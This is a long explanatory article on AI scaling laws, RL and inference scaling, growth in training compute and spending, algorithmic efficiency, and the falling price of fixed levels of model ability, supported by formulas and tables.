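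The exact formula can still be improved. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas. In one test, the combined formula's error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of Chinchilla's, but it was only slightly better for the most distant predictions.

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if the goal is the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take about half as much.

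### What the laws imply about progress over time

Neither formula contains time. They describe how loss falls as compute grows, and they leave open how fast compute will grow. If compute doubles every T months, Kaplan's law becomes

$$L(t) = L_0 \cdot 2^{-0.05\,t/T}$$

and the loss takes 20 doubling times to halve. That is ten years if compute doubles every six months, and 40 years if it doubles every two years. If compute stops growing, the loss stops falling.

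Steady improvement therefore needs exponentially growing inputs. Suppose a developer's largest training run uses one unit of compute this year and one more unit each year after that. After nine years it uses ten units, and the loss has fallen by 11%. Cutting the loss by another 11% takes 90 more years. Scaling laws are closer to Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, because the exponent is so small that each doubling of compute lowers the loss by nearly the same amount as the last. They don't support the idea that ability doubles every fixed number of months.

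A scaling law is also specific to one training method. A better method can reach the same loss with less compute, so models can improve even with the same amount of compute. The law cannot predict when someone will find such a method.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

Nobody has derived these exponents from first principles. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the gas laws, which relate pressure and volume correctly without describing individual molecules, and hoped that someone would find a theory that explains them.

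One rough idea is that the exponent may be about one divided by the number of features that matter in the data. If a quantity depends on a single feature, as temperature on a mountain might depend on height, halving the distance between measurements takes twice as many of them. With ten features, it takes 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000 times as many. Kaplan's exponent for data, 0.095, would correspond to between ten and eleven features.

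Another explanation is based on some patterns in language being common and most being rare. In the "quantization model", one of several theories that *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) cites, a language model learns separate facts and skills in order of how often they are useful, and the n-th is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/n<sup>1+a</sup>. Once the model has learned the first n, the error from the remaining ones is roughly proportional to 1/n<sup>a</sup>, which is a power law. Returns would then diminish because each further improvement comes from rarer knowledge.

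### The supply of text

If the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Chinchilla's training already used its main collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. The runs used to derive the formula included each text at most once, so the formula doesn't cover training on the same text repeatedly.

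More parameters can only partly make up for too little training text. According to the corrected formula, making Chinchilla infinitely large but still training it on 1.4 trillion tokens would remove only about half of its loss above the floor. Text quality also matters, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text in them was good.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their own scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. Above about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They described that point as many powers of ten away. Gopher and Chinchilla, at about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each, came close to it within two years, and the largest training runs of 2025 used more than 100 times as much compute as either. Developers got past that point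 partly by training on much more text than Kaplan's team had recommended.

### From loss to useful ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which matter little. Whether a model solves a calculation may depend on a few digits, which hardly affect the average. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do, or none. Chinchilla's loss on a standard sample of web pages was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla gave almost a fifth fewer wrong answers on the MMLU benchmark. It still did worse than Gopher in four of the benchmark's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

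Small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that does so 99.5% of the time completes 61%. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". A developer can use a scaling law to forecast its next model's loss quite well, but must test the model to find out which tasks it can do.

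### S-curves in reinforcement learning

All these laws describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. Because the program checks each answer, researchers can fit a curve directly to the share of problems solved.

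Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of the problems, and regularly let the model try each of those 16 times. An S-curve fitted the share of correct answers, R, better than a power law did:

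$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, A the ceiling, C<sub>mid</sub> the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. For the team's best recipe, B was about 2 in one set of runs. At that steepness, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes nine times the compute, and further compute can add only the remaining 10%.

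The curve also predicted well. In the longest run, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the model's performance stayed close to it up to 100,000. This forecast covers only one doubling of compute, so it supports the method but isn't a demanding test.

The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, and a larger model overtook the small one with a sixth as much RL compute. A developer that reaches a plateau can therefore sometimes raise it. However, the 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and some runs stopped improving on outside tests while their scores on these problems kept rising.

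According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the S-shape may matter little in practice, because the plateau usually appears only after far more training than most developers can afford. A simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped one. Both laws gave reliable predictions for mathematics up to about twice the compute, and less reliable ones for coding and planning. The simpler law cannot hold for ever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems.

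### The cost of thinking longer

RL also teaches models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Every token takes computation, so a model can use more compute on a hard question by writing more. This is called inference scaling, and it makes each answer more expensive.

Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that longer reasoning accounts for most of the recent progress. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the gains from using more compute to answer questions with the gains from using more compute for reinforcement learning (RL), based on a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times as much compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20%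 to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's next model, o3, roughly fits this estimate.

RL was a bargain at first only because developers started with so little of it. Suppose pre-training costs 100 units.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
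| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero model was near the top of this table, with RL at 3.75% of pre-training compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. By July 2025, xAI appeared to have reached the third row with Grok 4. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase might still be worthwhile, but that cheap growth in RL was nearly over. He expected that developers would then have to rely mainly on longer reasoning, which adds cost every time someone uses the model.

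Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from RL come largely with longer answers, but disputes how much this will hold progress back. Ord read his slopes off a few points on a chart whose horizontal axis had no numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, which were much smaller than OpenAI's, performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under the best recipe as under a common older one.

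Epoch also objects that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch adds that this trend may slow, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

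Ord and Epoch can both be right, because Ord describes the cost of reaching a new level of ability and Epoch describes the cost of a level already reached. If the next level takes ten times as much computation per answer and costs fall tenfold in a year, users will pay the same per answer for the new level next year as they pay for today's level now. If costs fall only fivefold, they will pay twice as much.

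A higher cost per task can also mean that models are taking on bigger tasks, just as a person charges more for a day's work than for an hour's, according to *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a human on the longest tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. At that price, letting a model think ten times as long would raise its cost to about 30% of a human's, while letting it think a hundred times as long would make it about three times as expensive as a human.

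## Growth in training compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency

If each doubling of training compute lowers a model's loss by only a few percent, the pace of progress depends on how fast developers can keep doubling compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the first widely quoted source on this rate, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about seven times every two years. Over the whole period, it had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase.

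The series ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Developers rarely published their training compute, so OpenAI estimated it in two ways. The first was to count operations. AlexNet processed 1.2 million images 90 times, at about 4.5 billion operations per image, for a total of a little under 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The second was to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilization of one third. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, which gives nearly the same total. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size make little difference to a 300,000-fold increase.

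Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. Until 2014 researchers typically trained on one to eight GPUs, so a laboratory could multiply its compute by ten without spending much. By 2018 the largest runs used hardware worth several million dollars. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

### Slower growth after 2017

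*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. For the largest models, from late 2015 on, it doubled more slowly, every ten months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1).

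The two studies' results agree for the years both cover. In the larger dataset, the doubling time from September 2012 to December 2017 is 3.7 months. Growth slowed afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017.

Sevilla and colleagues offered two interpretations. Either a single trend slowed down, or a few rich companies jumped far ahead around 2016 and then continued at a slower rate from that higher level. The team preferred the second interpretation but admitted that it had first picked out the large models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold to match. Other thresholds gave similar doubling times of 10 to 12 months. The team suggested that the slower growth could be due to the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across thousands of chips, limited budgets and companies'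 secrecy about their largest models.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) had already shown with simple arithmetic that the 3.4-month trend would have to end. It estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about \$10 million. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price took four to twelve years to fall tenfold, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would reach \$200 billion, about 1% of American GDP, in five to six years. A company with a research budget of \$20 billion would become unable to fund the largest experiment a year or so earlier.

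Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar projection in *AI and Compute*. If the growth trend in training compute continued, training the largest model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling in training compute had held "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. By their figures, though, GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. By mid-2025, the trend implied about a thousand times more compute than the largest known training run had used. They were right that the trend would break, but although growth has since been slower, it has still been much faster than Moore's law.

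Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in 2019, that the original trend could be evidence against powerful AI being near as well as for it. If the progress of those years required 300,000 times as much compute, then progress is expensive, and it should slow when developers can no longer afford such increases.

### Fivefold growth a year since 2020

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times a year. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months, or 4.6 times in two years.

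The estimated growth rate of training compute depends on which models are included. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models had grown 9.5 times a year since 2017. These models started small, and once they caught up with the rest of the field, around the time of GPT-3, growth among the largest of them slowed to about fivefold a year. Among the ten largest AI models of any kind, growth after 2018 was 4.2 times a year if Epoch left out two versions of AlphaGo and 3.3 times if it included them, a difference greater than the width of some of the published error margins.

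Individual models offer a simple check. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The increase is 25-fold in 28 months:

$$25^{12/28} \approx 4.0 \text{ times a year}$$

Fivefold growth would have put Grok 4 at about 8.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. From GPT-3 (May 2020, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) to Grok 4, training compute grew 4.2 times a year. But if the estimated 25-fold increase is off by a factor of two in either direction, the yearly rate could be anywhere from 3 to 5.3. The check therefore supports a figure of four to five but is too imprecise to show which is closer.

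Developers of the best models now publish so little that some estimates of training compute are based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated in this way that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. It would be circular to use such an estimate as evidence that more compute produces higher scores.

Newer models don't always use more training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, because OpenAI was getting more out of the later stages of training and was in a hurry to release. OpenAI did not lack chips, since by the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and used roughly half of them for research and training. Running at a third of their peak speed, that half could have repeated Grok 4's entire training in about three weeks.

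Much of this computing goes into experiments. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to a projected \$9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, mentions a suspicion that Grok 4 shows what happens without such experiments. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals, perhaps because it lacked their improvements in method.

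In mid-2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Had the fivefold trend continued, the largest run by then would have used about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Either growth has slowed, or a developer has trained a larger model without publishing enough information to estimate its compute.

### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed each one achieves and the training time. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018 for the largest models.

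| Factor | Growth per year (80% interval) | Doubling time | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times (1.36 to 1.48) | 24 months | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times (1.50 to 1.91) | 16 months | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 times (1.37 to 1.71) | 20 months | 33% |

The shares are calculated from the doublings that each factor contributes. Together the three factors give growth of 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times for training compute in the same analysis, because Epoch doesn't have all three figures for every model. Developers may also be using more of their chips' capacity, but Epoch had utilization figures for only 22 models and left this out.

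Training time cannot keep growing for long. The developer of a very long run would do better to wait and start later with newer chips and methods. Suppose the run must end on a fixed date, and the developer cannot change anything once it has begun. If the computing power and methods available at the start improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length L is worth

$$L \cdot e^{-rL}$$

in effective compute, apart from a constant. The first factor is the extra time and the second is the cost of starting with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/r. If the starting position improves 3.8-fold a year, r is 1.33 and the best length is nine months.

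Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, and expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). In its analysis, which begins in 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, and its doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months.

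### The cost of a training run

At the hardware trend of 49% more computing per dollar each year, fivefold growth in compute requires spending to rise by

$$\frac{5}{1.49} \approx 3.4 \text{ times a year}$$

Measured in doublings, a quarter of the growth in training compute comes from more compute per dollar and three quarters from larger budgets. Epoch's direct estimate of the growth in training costs, 3.5 times a year, is almost the same as the spending growth this split implies. Most of the growth in training compute therefore depends on companies continuing to increase their spending.

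*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives a lower rate. It spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and finds that the cost of the most expensive runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). AI chips and staff were the largest costs, while energy made up only 2 to 6%. The study projects that the largest runs will cost more than \$1 billion by 2027.

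A rough calculation suggests that Grok 4 came close two years earlier. An H100 running at a third of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 420 million GPU-hours. At \$2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about \$830 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. At the higher rental prices of October 2026, it would cost more than \$1.1 billion.

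If the largest run cost \$830 million in mid-2025 and that cost grew 2.4 times a year, it would reach \$66 billion by mid-2030. At Epoch's rate of 3.5 times a year, it would reach about \$440 billion.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Developers also learn to train a model of the same quality with less compute. To estimate this gain in algorithmic efficiency, researchers usually collect models from different years, fit a formula for how performance rises with compute, and attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that economists measure productivity in much the same way. The unexplained improvement also reflects errors in the compute estimates and unmeasured changes, such as cleaner training text.

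*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied this approach to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard samples of text. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures performance by a single capability score, C, that combines results from many tests. Its basic model is a straight line:

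$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here F is training compute, k is the gain in score each time compute is multiplied by e, and b represents the quality of the methods. The main analysis assumes that better methods raise only b. If b rises by Δb, a developer needs e<sup>Δb/k</sup> times less compute for the same score, at any model size. The resulting estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

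Better methods could also raise k, and then the compute savings would grow with scale. Suppose a new method raises k by 10% and matches the old one at some small amount of compute. A model that needed 100 times that amount with the old method would need 66 times with the new one, a saving by a factor of 1.5. For a model that needed a million times that amount, the factor would be 3.5. A laboratory that tested the method only on small models would underestimate how much compute it saves on large ones.

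Researchers disagree about the importance of changes in scaling exponents over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested versions of its formula that allowed for these changes, but they were so small that the main model omits them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend heavily on model scale. Experiments that removed individual innovations from small models could explain less than a tenfold gain, although earlier estimates for the whole period ran into the tens of thousands. When models were trained at several scales, the gain from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, grew substantially with scale. So did the gain from replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's. Efficiency improved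 by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers of the largest models, but the gains for small models were much closer to those from better hardware.

The experiments are better evidence on this point than the statistical fits. The largest models are usually also the newest, so a fit to historical data can hardly separate gains that come with time from gains that come with size. But the experiments used small models, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

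The result also means that "three times a year" is an average for a field whose models were growing quickly. A university group that trains the same small model every year should expect much slower gains. If developers stopped scaling up, they would benefit less from methods that work best at large scale and would find it harder to discover such methods.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. It equals the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with that year's methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and doubles every 3.1 months. At that rate it doubles 7.8 times in two years, well above the popular claim.

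The uncertainties also multiply. The first three rows of the table use the low, central and high values from the published ranges. In the last two rows, training compute grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the current growth rate of new AI computing capacity worldwide.

| Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
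| 4 times | 1.8 times | 7.2 times | 4.2 months | 20,000 times |
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 3.1 months | 760,000 times |
| 6 times | 5.3 times | 32 times | 2.4 months | 32 million times |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 4.1 months | 24,000 times |
| 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 4.5 times | 5.5 months | 1,900 times |

After five years, the highest of the first three estimates is about 1,600 times the lowest. The extremes are less likely than the middle, because each requires both factors to be at the same end of their ranges. Still, a forecast that depends on effective compute in 2030 can easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

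Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects this assumption because past progress has favoured large models. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise ability only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms would achieve little until the developer had built more data centres. The truth probably lies between independence and this extreme, so if compute growth slows, the last row of the table is more plausible than the one above it.

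Effective compute is also still an input, so a 15-fold increase doesn't make a model 15 times as capable.

### Capital spending and the supply of chips

Companies pay for training out of a much larger budget. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
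|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. The company has committed to spending about \$50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times as much as in 2025.

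The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply only if runs become longer or if a single run uses a larger share of the world's chips. Run length may reach its limit around 2027. The share can still rise, because most AI computing currently happens outside the leading laboratories. But Epoch AI expects those laboratories to take a much larger share within a few years, and after that their computing could grow only about as fast as chip production.

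Faster production would require more spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about \$725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times after first-quarter results and reported by Tom's Hardware. The table extends this growth rate to later years and compares the spending with American GDP in 2025, about \$30.5 trillion.

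| Year | Capital spending at 77% growth | Compared with US GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | \$0.7 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2027 | \$1.3 trillion | 4.2% |
| 2028 | \$2.3 trillion | 7.4% |
| 2029 | \$4.0 trillion | 13% |
| 2030 | \$7.1 trillion | 23% |

By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, and NASA's budget during the Apollo program was 0.8%, according to Epoch AI. These four companies plan to spend three times the Apollo share, though they build data centers all over the world and not all of the money goes to AI.

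Even this growth wouldn't increase the chip supply fivefold each year. With 49% more computing per dollar, 77% more spending buys about 2.6 times as much computing, close to the factor of 2.5 that Epoch observes. For fivefold growth, capital spending would have to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year and would pass \$8 trillion in 2028.

### What would slow growth first

Money is likely to become a constraint before physical limits do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares, and they need investors who believe that AI revenue will grow fast enough to repay them. Higher memory prices add to their costs.

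Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, but chips cannot run without it. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, when it used as much power as roughly 1.5 million American homes. Its estimated computing capacity grew 17-fold in that time while its power use grew about tenfold, so efficiency gains accounted for only a small part of the growth. If its power use kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030. By Epoch's conversion, that would supply more than 360 million homes, over twice as many as the United States has.

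Construction time sets a nearer limit. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies must start work in 2026 on most of the sites they plan to open in 2028. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the record will have taken at least 11 months to double. Developers can use more capacity than one site provides by spreading a training run over several, but they then have to move large amounts of data between sites.

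Epoch nevertheless expects the current trends to continue through 2030. For training compute to keep pace, the leading developers' budgets would have to grow much faster than total spending on chips for several more years. If these developers' share of the world's chips and the length of their training runs stop rising, training compute will grow only as fast as the chip supply. At today's rate, it would double every nine months, or about 2.6 doublings in two years.

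## The falling price of a fixed level of AI ability

The price users pay to run a trained model with a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers measure different things.

The usual way to measure this price is to choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it on each date. The price falls in steps, whenever a new model or a price cut undercuts everything before it. Companies charge less for input tokens, which the user sends, than for output tokens, which the model writes. Epoch AI combines the two prices into an average that gives the input price three times the weight of the output price. GPT-4 cost \$30 per million input tokens and \$60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, so its combined price was \$37.50 per million tokens.

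### GPT-3.5's level for seven cents

The best-known example comes from Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025). GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 64.8% on the MMLU benchmark. Using a model that performed at that level cost \$20 per million tokens in November 2022 and \$0.07 in October 2024. Epoch's data include the intermediate prices.

| Date | Cheapest model at or above 64.8% | Score | Price per million tokens |
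|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 64.8% | \$20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 68% | \$2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | 68% | \$0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 71% | \$0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 79% | \$0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 71% | \$0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B (Google) | 75% | \$0.07 |

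The price fell 286-fold, or about eight halvings. Stanford HAI puts the period at "approximately 18 months", but the first and last dates in Epoch's data are 22 months apart. The price therefore halved every 2.7 months and fell 22-fold a year, rather than the 43-fold a year that an 18-month period would imply.

Two fifths of the halvings happened in the first three months, when OpenAI released a version of its own model at a tenth of the price. Over the next 19 months, the price fell another 29-fold, or about 8-fold a year, which is still a halving every four months. The last model in the table is also clearly better than the first.

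### How the threshold changes the rate

Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and users' preferences between chatbots. Each time a model set a new record on a benchmark, Epoch fitted a straight line, on a log scale, to the falling price of reaching that score. The rates of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch dropped all data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold, equivalent to the price halving about every seven weeks. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not last.

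Both ends of the range depend heavily on the choice of threshold. In Epoch's fits, the price of scoring 64.8% on MMLU falls about 16-fold a year, while the price of scoring 68% falls only 9-fold. The two fits use the same models and prices, except that the second leaves out GPT-3.5, at \$20, because it doesn't reach 68%.

The 900-fold yearly rate comes from four models that reached 53% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, within seven months of each other in 2024. GPT-4o cost \$7.50 in May, and Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, cost \$0.12 in December. The price actually fell about 60-fold, and the yearly rate assumes that it would have kept falling at the same pace. Phi 4 scored exactly 53%, and Epoch's standard error on the test is around three points. If it had scored one point lower, the cheapest model at that level at the end of the year would have been DeepSeek-V3,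 which cost four times as much.

Starting from record scores also biases estimates towards fast price declines, because a record-setting model is usually large and expensive, and nobody has yet had time to build a cheaper one. The benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, since a developer can train a small model in ways that raise its test scores more than its usefulness. Epoch suspects that this has become more common since 2024.

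### From price per token to price per question

A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use if it needs ten times as many of them. Epoch left reasoning models out of its price series for this reason. For the other models, it checked the total cost of running a benchmark and found declines similar to those in price per token. Where the two differed most, the cost of running the benchmark fell 200-fold a year, while the price per token fell 400-fold.

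*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) includes reasoning models and calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by their price. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The estimates below are for models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval |
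|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The team summarises this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price a year, or a halving every four to five months. The programming estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no fall. When the team included every model in its data, even those that were worse value than earlier ones, the estimates dropped to 3.8-fold for science and 7-fold for mathematics.

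Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are much lower than Epoch's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data leave out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that the decline was faster when 2023 was left out. The range of scores probably matters more. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, and a single estimate for all scores is between those two rates.

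### Why the best models cost more to run

While a fixed score became cheaper to reach, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. These rates are rough, because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark in that period.

| Model | Share of questions solved | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
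|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, year 1 | 50% | \$10.00 | 2,000 | 2 cents |
| Small model, year 2 | 50% | \$1.00 | 2,000 | 0.2 cents |
| Small reasoning model, year 2 | 50% | \$0.50 | 20,000 | 1 cent |
| Best model, year 2 | 80% | \$5.00 | 40,000 | 20 cents |

A user who is content with 50% pays a tenth as much in year 2. A user who always wants the best model pays ten times as much, even though its tokens cost half as much. The small reasoning model has the cheapest tokens in the table, at a twentieth of the first model's price, but its answers still cost half as much as the first model's.

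Real costs can be far higher than in this example. OpenAI spent about \$3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models costs thousands of dollars. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes these costs as a challenge for testing new abilities before they become common.

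Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved about half as fast if spending had stayed constant. Higher spending made much less difference on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. A model that cost \$0.10 to run on the mathematics test could match the score of a model that had cost \$1.00 three months earlier.

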